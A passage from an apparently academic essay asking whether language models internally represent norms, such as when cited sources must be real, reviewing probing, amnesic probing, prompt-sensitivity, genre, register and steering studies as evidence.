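| Wording | Behaviour can change | No change | No change, unless "for" and "against" are among the cues |
| Context label | No change | Behaviour can change | No change |
| Norm | No change | Change only if the requirement differs | Behaviour changes |

If a model combines all three, the results will show how much each contributes.

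### Why the context label is the hardest rival

For any h and n, it is possible to define

g(c) = h(n(c))

A model that has only context labels and the habits given by this g produces the same output for every prompt as a model that represents the norm. As long as the rule for each context stays fixed, we cannot tell the two models apart from their behaviour.

Training could plausibly produce such habits. A model might connect the label "research article" with names it has seen attached to real work, and "short story" with made-up names. The habits would fail in contexts too unfamiliar for the model to have formed one, or if someone changed the rule, but neither happens often in ordinary use.

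Someone who favors the label explanation can still account for a changed rule by proposing finer labels, such as separate ones for mock and sincere afterwords. Researchers can prevent this move by deciding before the experiment which differences count as differences of context.

The explanations also predict different internal states. If the model computes n(c) as an intermediate step, all contexts with the same requirement should share a state, and changing that state should have the same effect on articles, theses and sincere afterwords. If the model has a separate habit for each, changing the habit for articles should not affect afterwords.

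Harding notes that two properties may go together so closely in the training data that researchers can't change the information about one without changing the other. It may then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. This may be the case for some norms. For example, "this is a research article" and "the sources here must be real" go together in nearly all of a model's training text.

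### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose researchers collect requests for twenty kinds of text and train a probe that distinguishes, almost without error, the requests that permit invented sources from those that don't. The probe may only have identified the kind of text and memorised which kinds permit invention. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a similar problem with grammar, where a probe for grammatical categories may be identifying individual words and predicting the category from those.

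Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the check with random labels. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again. A probe can learn random tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define

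selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe built as a small neural network scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. Much of the neural network's success on real parts of speech could therefore have been memorisation. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

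For norms, the control task would randomly label each of the twenty kinds of text "permitted" or "forbidden". If the probe learned these labels as easily as the real ones, its success would be no evidence of anything beyond a context label, but it wouldn't show that the norm was absent either. Such low selectivity, Barez and colleagues note, means that researchers can't tell what the probe has exploited. With only twenty labels to memorise, selectivity would probably be low whatever the model represents.

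A recent variation suits the problem better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written-out reasoning would work. Patches from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control on AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average margin was 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. For norms, researchers would shuffle labels within one kind of text. That requires prompts that vary the rule but keep the kind of text the same, such as the two versions of the April request.

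Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the activations contain the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses such information by deleting it. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed from BERT's activations the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this, training a new probe on what remained each time, until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

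In Elazar and colleagues' study of BERT, probes could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Removing that information didn't harm BERT's word prediction, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% accuracy. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some of that drop came from removing so many directions, since removing the same number at random cut accuracy to 56.5%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy didn't correlate with importance for word prediction. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model can carry information in a layer without using it there. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

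The deletion method had flaws. In two of the three cases that *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) examined, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. Two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, removed the property more precisely.

The gap between carrying information and using it remains a concern in *Decodability is Not Causality*. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a task with competing candidate answers. When the model gave the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer could still find the right one 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. Similarly, a probe might read "sources must be real" from the same activations that produce an invented source.

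A probe can also fail on activations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the objects changed the models' count, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but patching them had no effect.

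### Could a model follow a norm without representing it?

All of this assumes that there may be a state to find. One objection is that a norm could be spread through the weights as a set of dispositions, with no state that stands for it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The weights alone can make a model behave as a norm requires.
2. If they do, the activations for a given request need to carry only the kind of text, and nothing about what it requires.
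3. Having a norm just means having the right dispositions, such as complying with it and objecting when others break it.
4. So a model can have the citation norm even though none of its internal states represents it.

The claim about the weights is sound for a norm that never changes because, as the function g shows, the weights can connect each kind of text directly to the right behaviour. Leibo and colleagues say something similar about people's implicit norms. But a model's weights normally stay the same during a conversation. If the model invents sources when the editors voted for the proposal and not when they voted against it, the difference must reach the output through the activations. Someone who holds the dispositional view can reply that this difference is only a scattered trace of the editors' decision, and that the weights dispose the model to react to it. That is possible, but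 less likely if announcements in quite different words lead to the same internal state, and if changing that state changes how often the model invents sources.

The claim about activations covers only what they need to contain, so training may still produce a state for the requirement, perhaps because one shared state is more efficient than separate habits for articles, theses and afterwords. Yetman argues that representations give a unified explanation of robust behaviour. A squirrel may reach a bird feeder under many conditions, and a purely physical account would be different for each, whereas one account in terms of its goal and its sense of space covers them all. Similarly, if a model cited only real sources across many unfamiliar kinds of academic writing, a shared state would be the simpler explanation, although that wouldn't prove the state exists.

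Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions are enough for having a mental state. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire in order of how much internal structure they require, starting with those that define mental states by dispositions. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A similar definition could work for accepting a norm. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They defend their own conditions on practical grounds, because we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but much better access to the models' internal states.

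Under the dispositional definition, a model with a rich enough g would count as having the norm. But it would still work as the label explanation describes, and would still be likely to fail when a context was unfamiliar or a rule changed. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who concludes that a model lacks a norm because it doesn't represent it, but it doesn't show that the two mechanisms are the same.

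Several findings together would favour the dispositional view. The model would follow the norm in a wide range of contexts and object when others broke it, but probes would detect only the kind of text, not the requirement itself. Researchers would find no shared state that they could change to alter behaviour in all the contexts with the same rule. Retraining the model to cite differently in articles would not change how it cites in theses, and stating a new rule in the prompt would have little effect.

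It would be hard to establish that a model has no internal state representing a norm, because the methods can miss one. Elazar and colleagues, for example, removed only what linear probes could detect. A failure to find a norm representation would be stronger evidence if the same methods had found one in a model deliberately built to contain it. Harding also leaves open a more radical possibility, that talk of representation is entirely misleading for these models and the only true explanations describe either their overall behaviour or their arithmetic.

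## Evidence that wording alone drives the response

The wording explanation predicts that a model's behaviour can change when only the wording of the prompt changes. Researchers have tested this prediction many times, mostly on questions with a right answer.

### Sentence patterns as a cue

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a cue that few readers would notice, the order of the parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a participle. If many geography questions in the training data share that pattern, a model might come to treat the pattern itself as a sign of geography. To find out, they compared five versions of a prompt:

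- the exact wording from training, "Where is Paris located?"
- synonyms in the same pattern, "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- an antonym in the same pattern, "Where is Paris undefined?"
- random words in the same pattern, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
- a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and drops the pattern, "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

A trained model answered "France" even when asked the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". This proves little by itself, because a model trained on text that often mentions Paris and France together might say "France" whatever the question.

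The main experiment separates the two possibilities. Shaib and colleagues took OLMo-2, a family of open models, and trained it further on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had a sentence pattern of its own. They then tested the model on facts in their usual pattern and in the pattern of another subject area. A model that had simply memorised pairs of names would do equally well on both. These are the results for the 7B model, which has about seven billion parameters:

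| Version | Example, for a fact about X's country | Accuracy, own area's pattern | Accuracy, another area's pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonym | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | 0.90 | 0.49 |
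| Random words | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between X and … | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The model had often learned the fact but failed to produce it when the sentence had the wrong form. A larger model didn't help. The 13B version fell from 0.94 to 0.40 on the exact wording, and the versions without post-training showed similar drops.

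In the antonym row, the model seems to ignore a reversal of meaning, but the original answer is still reasonable because the example is close to a double negation. Something that lacks a detachment from X is connected to X. The row with random words is a cleaner test of pattern without meaning, and there the model mostly failed. Accuracy on random words in the area's own pattern was between 0.07 and 0.28 across all three model sizes, with and without post-training, so the model didn't usually respond as it did to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" in this experiment.

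The drop between the two columns could also reflect a fairly reasonable response to the prompts. Shaib and colleagues kept the vocabulary neutral so that no word would reveal the kind of fact, and every sentence says only that two things have some connection. That left the sentence pattern as the main clue to which fact was expected. Some of the errors therefore look sensible. When the 7B model was given Catalonia in the pattern used for what kind of thing something is, it answered "province", which was scored as wrong because the expected answer was "Spain".

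An answer like "province" could come from the wording alone or from a context label. In the second case, the pattern may have put the model into a state that represents "the answer should be a kind of thing", and the answer may have followed from that state. The experiment measured only outputs, so its results can't distinguish the two explanations. It also used a single pattern for each kind of fact, whereas research articles contain a great many. Finally, it tested factual recall rather than writing, so a model could do badly on it and still cite only real works in a thesis.

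### Models that nobody trained for the test

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in released models. They used prompts from FlanV2, a collection of training tasks with standard templates, and rewrote the templates in the same ways. One task was to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms, switching from in-area to cross-area templates lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B, from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 0.33.

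These drops are hard to interpret because of how the study sorted the templates. It counted a template as in-area for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-area if the model had answered incorrectly. But a template that leads a model to a wrong answer in its original wording will probably do so with synonyms too, so some drop would appear even if sentence patterns didn't cause it. The synthetic experiment doesn't have this problem because the researchers assigned the patterns themselves.

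The other rows don't fit the pattern account very well either. A model that relies on sentence patterns should do well on antonyms and random words within an area. On the tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. By the paper's classification, good results with synonyms and poor ones with antonyms and random words suggest that a model relies on particular words. GPT-4o had a stranger result on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 0.89 with random words in the instruction and 0.44 with synonyms.

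A correct answer to a garbled instruction doesn't necessarily indicate shallow processing. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues gave people irrelevant instructions and found that they reliably ignored the instructions and did the underlying task. A person who sees two sentences to compare can guess what the question must have been, and a model may do something similar.

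Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on FlanV2. They didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

### A direction that predicts compliance

If wording determines whether a model does what a prompt asks, the model's activations might reflect this. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in the activations that predicts whether the model's upcoming answer will comply with an instruction in the prompt. The direction they found predicted compliance on tasks the probe hadn't seen, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88, but did little better than chance on types of instruction the probe hadn't seen. Steering along the direction improved compliance slightly.

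Heo and colleagues then asked what the direction tracks, and concluded that it has more to do with how the prompt is phrased than with how hard the task is. This finding bears on surface cues, but it's the least secure part of the paper because it rests on 20 prompts with one type of instruction in two Llama-2 models, which were already old in 2024. The paper also leaves the direction's meaning open. The direction's failure to carry over to new types of instruction seems more informative to me than the phrasing result alone, because a state meaning "the prompt requires this" ought to carry over.

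Later work has mostly asked other questions, and the three papers described here neither confirm nor correct the claim about phrasing. The companion paper *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) found that internal states help somewhat in estimating whether a model has complied, but not enough in complicated cases. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computed a separate vector for each instruction, such as one about the format of the answer. When the prompt didn't state the instruction, models complied about 10% of the time, and adding the vector raised this considerably. An activation can therefore produce the behaviour without any of the instruction's words in the prompt. *SAIF* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features that correspond to instructions.

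### How much answers still vary

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the largest reported effects of prompt format, which come from older models. Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats that differed only in details such as separators, capitals and spacing. In another study, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos, spacing errors and similar noise lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5, counting the worst version of each kind. Paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in its usual settings.

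The result for Claude Opus 4.5 counts somewhat against the wording explanation. If the answer depended on familiar phrases, paraphrasing should do more harm than typos, because a paraphrase can replace most of a sentence's words and its structure, while a typo leaves both nearly intact. Typos may make words harder to recognise, which would hurt a model under any of the three explanations. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

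Some of the measured variation also comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve templates per benchmark. The usual automatic scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options or searches the output for a fixed format, so it can miss a correct answer that is phrased differently. Under such scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation was 0.005. In *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which used 140,000 generated answers, differences in accuracy between formats also depended strongly on whether a program could parse the answer.

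Yet *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the judge and still found large effects. The researchers tested eight open models on mathematics and general knowledge problems, reworded each problem about twenty times, and had another model check that the correct answer stayed the same. On average, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one version was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every version.

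That number is less bad than it sounds, because a model with a 5% chance of failing each rewording would get through all twenty only 36% of the time. The figures for single changes are easier to interpret. Adding whitespace made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, retelling the problem as a short story made 27.9% wrong, and breaking it into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Hua and colleagues report average accuracy, which stays the same if a new template makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Thakur and colleagues count the individual answers that change. In Hua and colleagues' own human check, annotators gave all twelve answers to a question the same verdict for 73% of questions. For the other 27%, the template affected whether the answer was right. On a set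 of difficult science questions, all twelve verdicts matched for only 52%.

A language model is not a neutral judge either. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) points out that the judge's instructions are prompts too, so wording can influence both the answer and the score. Thakur and colleagues got similar results with different judges, but they haven't compared any of them with human judgments.

### From sensitivity to surface cues

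The argument from these results to the wording explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's behaviour changes when the wording changes and the situation stays the same.
2. If the model responded to the situation, or to what the situation requires, its behaviour wouldn't change.
3. So the model responds to wording and nothing else.

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for questions with a right answer. But the conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. They would show only that something besides the situation affects the model, and a label or a norm could also affect it.

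The second premise is also false as stated, because a model has to infer the situation from the words. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) notes that scientific text tends to be concise and formal, and literary text tends to be narrative. Tone is therefore evidence about context, and a model that ignored it would often guess the context wrong.

Suppose somebody asks for a paragraph of research on birdsong without saying what it is for, and suppose that theses and short stories are equally likely. Say that 20% of people writing theses make such a request in a casual tone, and 60% of people writing stories do. The model represents the norm correctly and invents sources in 90% of stories and 2% of theses. The chance of an invented source is then

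P(invention | x) = P(story | x) × 0.90 + P(thesis | x) × 0.02

If the request is casual, the probability that it is for a story is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 75%, and the model invents sources 68% of the time. If the request is formal, the probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80), or 33%, and the model invents sources 31% of the time. These made-up figures show that tone can more than double how often a model invents sources, even when the model represents the norm exactly.

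This defence doesn't cover cases where the student says that the paragraph is for her thesis. P(thesis | x) should then be close to 1 whatever her tone, so if casual wording still raised the rate of invention, uncertainty about the context couldn't explain it.

We should expect wording to matter more when the task is ambiguous, and there is some evidence that it does. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 prompts for the same classification task. Labels generally varied more from prompt to prompt on texts that human coders disagreed about, although this pattern differed between models.

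But ambiguity can't explain every failure. Extra whitespace doesn't change the meaning of a maths problem, yet it turned about one in nine right answers wrong. Rewording did the same to 18.5% of the answers in which the models had the most confidence. These failures show that the models are sensitive to surface form. They don't quite fit the wording explanation, in which a cue leads to a particular habit, because a model that gets a sum wrong after a line break may simply have made a mistake.

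People are sensitive to wording as well. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted a model's classifications by 8 to 28 points, while synonyms made little difference. It compares this to the effects survey researchers have long found in questionnaires. Li et al. (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same altered instructions. Both changed their answers when the set of labels or its format changed, but typos and reversed label order affected people less than models. People have norms despite questionnaire effects, so similar sensitivity can't show that a model lacks them. The models' greater sensitivity to typos and label order is more likely to be peculiar to them.

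To show that only wording matters, researchers would need prompts that change the task but keep the same words, like the two identically worded requests for a story and an article. Studies of prompt format instead keep the task fixed and vary the words. Prompts that put random words in a familiar sentence pattern come closer, because they remove the meaning and keep one cue. OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.22 on such prompts, so the sentence pattern alone wasn't enough to produce the answer. But these prompts also changed the vocabulary, so the model's accuracy could have fallen because it relies on familiar words.

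## How models encode genre and register

A model that is sensitive to wording may also have context labels. Researchers have looked for these labels in activations, and linguists have measured whether models vary their writing with context the way people do.

### Reading the kind of text from activations

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained probes to identify the genre of a passage from the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model. They wrote 68 prompts, used a version of Mistral to expand the set to 669, and generated answers to all of them with the same model. GPT-4 Turbo then split the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People checked the labels and removed mislabelled chunks. Each probe's input was the average of Mistral's activations over a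 chunk at one layer. The researchers trained the probes on four fifths of the chunks and tested them on the rest.

The score was the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the narrative genre, precision is the share of chunks the probe calls narrative that really are, and recall is the share of narrative chunks it finds. They averaged F1 over the genres so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. The best probe reached 0.98 on the dataset with five genres. On CORE, an existing corpus of web texts with eight categories, the best score was 0.71. Some CORE categories, such as news reports and sports reports, are hard to tell apart. On both datasets, the scores rose in deeper layers.

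As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral with random weights, and those probes did worse. This shows that training Mistral made genre easier to read from its activations. They also conclude that the original probes rely on true representations and not on spurious correlations. The control can't establish this, because training also makes vocabulary, topic and tone easier to read, and all of these correlate with genre. Code is full of brackets and semicolons, for example, and stories open with "Once upon a time". The paper gives no score for a classifier that only counts words, which might have done nearly as well on the first dataset.

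Another problem is that the labels don't separate text that has to be true from text that doesn't. When prompted for a tale about a machine that predicts the future, Mistral wrote about an inventor called Archimedes. GPT-4 Turbo labelled most of the paragraphs narrative, but it labelled the one about the machine's gears and pendulums explanatory. That label fairly describes how the paragraph reads, but a probe trained on such labels learns to group Archimedes' machine with real explanations of how clocks work, which have to be true. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the model represents this difference.

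### Recognising a genre or remembering the book

A model trained on *Dracula* might label a sentence from it as horror because it has memorized the book. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) tried to separate memorization from knowledge of style. They took single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 authors, and from another 30 novels in five genres: fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. They trained several models to identify the author or the genre. The two largest, Llama-3-8B and Flan-T5-XL, identified the genre correctly over 70% of the time. On novels left out of this training, their accuracy was about two and a half times chance, or about 50% with five genres.

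Hicke and Mimno tested for memorisation by asking the original models, without this extra training, who had written each excerpt. Llama-3-8B named the right author for 33% of the excerpts in the authorship set, and for 88% of those by Dickens. It did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages, as expected if their books appeared more often in its training data. Flan-T5-XL got only one excerpt in the set right. Llama therefore seems to rely partly on memorised books, while Flan-T5 seems to have learned the authors' styles during the extra training.

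The untrained models could also pick the genre from a list of five. Llama was right for 57% of excerpts and Flan-T5 for 44%, while guessing would give 20%. Flan-T5 had identified the writer for only four of those 1,800 excerpts, so it probably didn't remember which books they came from. Hicke and Mimno conclude that both models already had an internal representation of genre. The evidence is indirect, because it consists of the models' answers, and a single word such as "vampire" may often be enough to identify the genre.

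Removing capitals and punctuation made it harder for the trained models to identify authors but barely affected how well they identified genre. Masking proper nouns had a fairly small effect on both. Shuffling the words hurt performance much more, and Flan-T5-XL did worse than a simple classifier that ignores word order. So the model wasn't relying on vocabulary alone, although some of the drop may have occurred because shuffled sentences are strange.

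All five genres are fiction, in which writers may invent sources, so a model could tell the genres apart perfectly without representing when a source must be real. Genres can also have their own norms. Readers of detective stories, for example, expect a fair chance to solve the crime. One of the mysteries in the set, Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, upset some of them in 1926 because the narrator turns out to be the murderer. A model can recognise a sentence from the book as mystery without representing the norm that readers should have a fair chance to solve the crime.

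### One word in two registers

Texts of different genres contain different words, so it is hard to tell from a genre dataset whether a probe has found the genre or the words. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing two uses of the same word. For example, "fire" is literal in a sentence about a big fire in London 300 years ago and slang in one that calls a movie "straight fire".

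The model starts with the same vector for "fire" in both sentences, so any difference in later activations at that word must come from the surrounding words, through attention. A feature that only detects the word "fire" is active in both sentences and can't distinguish slang from literal use. In a genre dataset, by contrast, a feature that only detects semicolons is a decent detector of code.

Kialy and colleagues collected 8,621 labelled uses of 163 such words in English, Hebrew and Russian. They ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, and used ready-made sparse autoencoders to break the activations at each target word into 131,072 features. They scored each feature i in each language by

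Δ(i) = P(i is active | slang) − P(i is active | literal)

One feature at layer 20 was active on 60% of the English slang uses and 8% of the literal ones. The researchers then compared the lists of the 100 highest-scoring features in each language.

| Features in the top 100 of | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all three languages | 9 | 10 |
| exactly two languages | 32 | 30 |
| only one language | 209 | 210 |

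Most of the features were therefore specific to one language, but the small shared group was larger than chance would produce. When Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, fewer than one feature on average appeared on all three lists, and no shuffle produced more than seven.

When one word is used in two senses, the neighbouring words still vary, and the senses differ in more than register. For example, "fire" is praise when used as slang but usually not when used literally. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that meaning, topic and emotional tone can differ between the two uses, and claim only that the features are strongly associated with informal register.

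The control has another gap. Δ pools all the words in a language, so if a word is slang in most of its examples, a feature for its literal meaning could score well. The words for "bomb" are among the five most common slang terms in both the Hebrew and the Russian data, so a feature for bombs might get onto both lists this way. Shuffling the labels separately for each word would rule this out. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole shared group, though, because about half of the shared features push the model's output towards recognisably informal words. The two highest-scoring ones at layer 20 push it towards words like "dudes", "vibes" and "swag".

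### Steering towards slang

To test whether the shared features affect what the model writes, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten shared features at layer 20 into one vector. They added multiples of this vector to the residual stream while Gemma completed 20 sentence openings in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of the completions from 0 to 1.

Six of the nine languages (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic) were not used to find the features. In these six, average formality fell from 0.55 with the strongest formal steering to 0.25 with the strongest informal steering. The correlation between the strength of the vector and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. With formal steering, Gemma continued "Yo, that party was" with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people". With informal steering, it wrote that the party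 was "LIT last night!"

Vectors built from random features made almost no difference. In a separate English test with a slightly wider range of strengths, formality stayed near 0.43 with random features but fell from 0.62 to 0.17 with the shared features. So disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the effect.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 in English but only 0.37 in Russian, and nobody compared the two for five of the six new languages. About one completion in ten switched language, usually to English, so the features may be partly tied to English slang.

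Even so, this is the best evidence here for an internal state that works like a label and affects the output. Steering made Thai sentences more casual, which a list of slang words in three other languages wouldn't do. The steering had its largest effects in the informal direction, so it is stronger evidence that the state can produce casual text than that casual text normally depends on it. It's also unclear how much of the situation the state represents. A feature might detect that a sentence sounds casual without representing that two friends are chatting.

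Kialy and colleagues scored only one aspect of style, formality. A request for "a quick para on the bird stuff" might well activate these features, and a model could respond by writing more loosely, inventing references, or both. The study's results support only the prediction that it would write more loosely.

### Whether models' own writing changes register

If models use such labels when they write, their texts should differ between registers the way human texts do. Linguists can check this with 67 grammatical features that Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. The features include past-tense verbs, nominalisations (nouns formed from other words, such as "investigation") and present participle clauses, as in "Turning to the window, she sighed".

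Researchers learn less from a model's writing if they give it the first half of a human text to continue, because the prompt already contains the patterns the model should produce. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues therefore described the situation instead in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026). For stories, they told the model that it was taking part in an online forum where people write short stories from prompts, and gave it one of the prompts. They tested seven open models on five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to computational linguistics papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news.

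For each register they compared 600 texts from each model with human texts, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. In simplified form it is

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

The score is based on how often each of the 67 features occurs in two groups of texts, and it is close to zero when the distributions match. Two samples of human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model's texts differed from the human texts by more than that in every register, and conversation was especially hard to match. Showing the models up to three human examples brought some closer, but none into the human range.

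The models used more nominalisations and participle clauses than people in every register, except for the Qwen models on short stories. An earlier study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found the same pattern when models continued human texts. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), models trained to follow instructions used present participle clauses two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations up to twice as often.

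Being unlike human writers isn't the same as failing to change register. Suppose that people use nominalisations at a rate h(r) in register r, and that a model always adds a constant amount a:

m(r) = h(r) + a

If a model's style differed from human style in the same way and by the same amount in every register, the model would still change its style between articles and stories exactly as people do. The distance that Nieth and colleagues measured would be too large in every register. Their result for academic writing doesn't look like such a constant difference. All the models except Apertus wrote introductions that were more narrative than human ones, while on short stories some models were less narrative than people and others weren't.

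Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had 16 models continue the first 500 words of human texts in English and Czech. In English, the version of Llama 3.1 not trained to follow instructions matched the human style best. Its continuations were about as close to the human ones as the two halves of a human text were to each other. Most models differed from the human texts in the same ways, for instance by packing in more information. Every model that could write Czech matched human style less closely in Czech than in English.

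They also compared GPT-3.5's chat version with a version that simply continues text. On two dimensions of style, the chat version's press and academic writing were roughly the same, but its fiction was even further from informational prose, which exaggerated the difference between the registers. One might expect this if the model treats a register as a label with stereotyped habits attached, but a single comparison between versions of an old model is weak evidence.

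Essays show the opposite tendency. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a language model had half as many pronouns as essays written without one, and a third more adjectives. Even when the models were supposed to make minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. The writers had argued from their own experience, and the models made the essays more impersonal and formal. A model's general habits can therefore override a text's existing register.

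None of these metrics measures whether a text is true. To keep the instruction-tuned models on task, Milička and colleagues told them that the English text didn't need to be factually correct as long as it fit stylistically. That is sensible in a benchmark for style, but it means a model could get a perfect score for academic prose that cites nonexistent works, because none of Biber's features depends on whether a citation is real.

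### Why a genre label is not a norm

A model needs something like a genre label to follow the citation norm, because the norm applies only to some kinds of text. The label is an input to the norm, part of c(x) in n(c(x), r). Evidence that a model has such a label is therefore compatible with both the label explanation and the norm explanation, and counts only against the view that the model maps surface cues directly to habits.

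A text's genre label and the requirement that its claims be true can vary separately. Horror and science fiction have different labels, but both allow invention. The paragraph about Archimedes' machine has the same label as an encyclopedia paragraph, but only the encyclopedia's claims have to be true.

The probes and features described here could do everything researchers have seen them do without containing the requirement that a research article's sources exist. People may understand that requirement as part of what "article" means, and one could argue that a full representation of the genre would include it too. To show that a model's label includes it, researchers would have to change the label and find that the model treats invented sources differently.

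Informal language also has norms, and the same gap appears there. "That party was lit" is fine in a message to a friend but would be hurtful in a letter to a widow about her husband's wake. Gemma's slang features could be equally active in both cases. To represent what is wrong with the letter, the model would also need to represent who is reading it and what she can expect from the writer.

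## What changes inside a model when invention is allowed

The citation norm depends on whether a sentence is true as well as on whether the text is a story. When the ornithologist tells his audience about Hollis in the car park, the sentence is false, but the author is free to write it. To follow the norm by representing it, a model needs to represent both that Hollis never existed and that he doesn't have to exist in this text. A model could also follow the norm using a single state that means roughly "this is right to say here", with a high value for Hollis in the story and a low value for him in the article.

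Let t(s) be 1 if the sentence s is true and 0 if it is false, and let a(s, c) be 1 if s is acceptable in context c. As far as this norm goes,

- a(s, c) = t(s) if c requires truth
- a(s, c) = 1 if c permits invention

In an article, t and a always have the same value, so training a probe on articles can't show which one it detects. They differ only when a sentence is false and its context permits false sentences. Most research on how models represent truth internally uses plain factual statements, for which t and a are equal, but a few recent experiments separate them.

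### Truth directions

A truth direction is a line in activation space with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other. Researchers find one by fitting a linear probe to the activations for statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France". The probe can then score any new statement by its position along the line.

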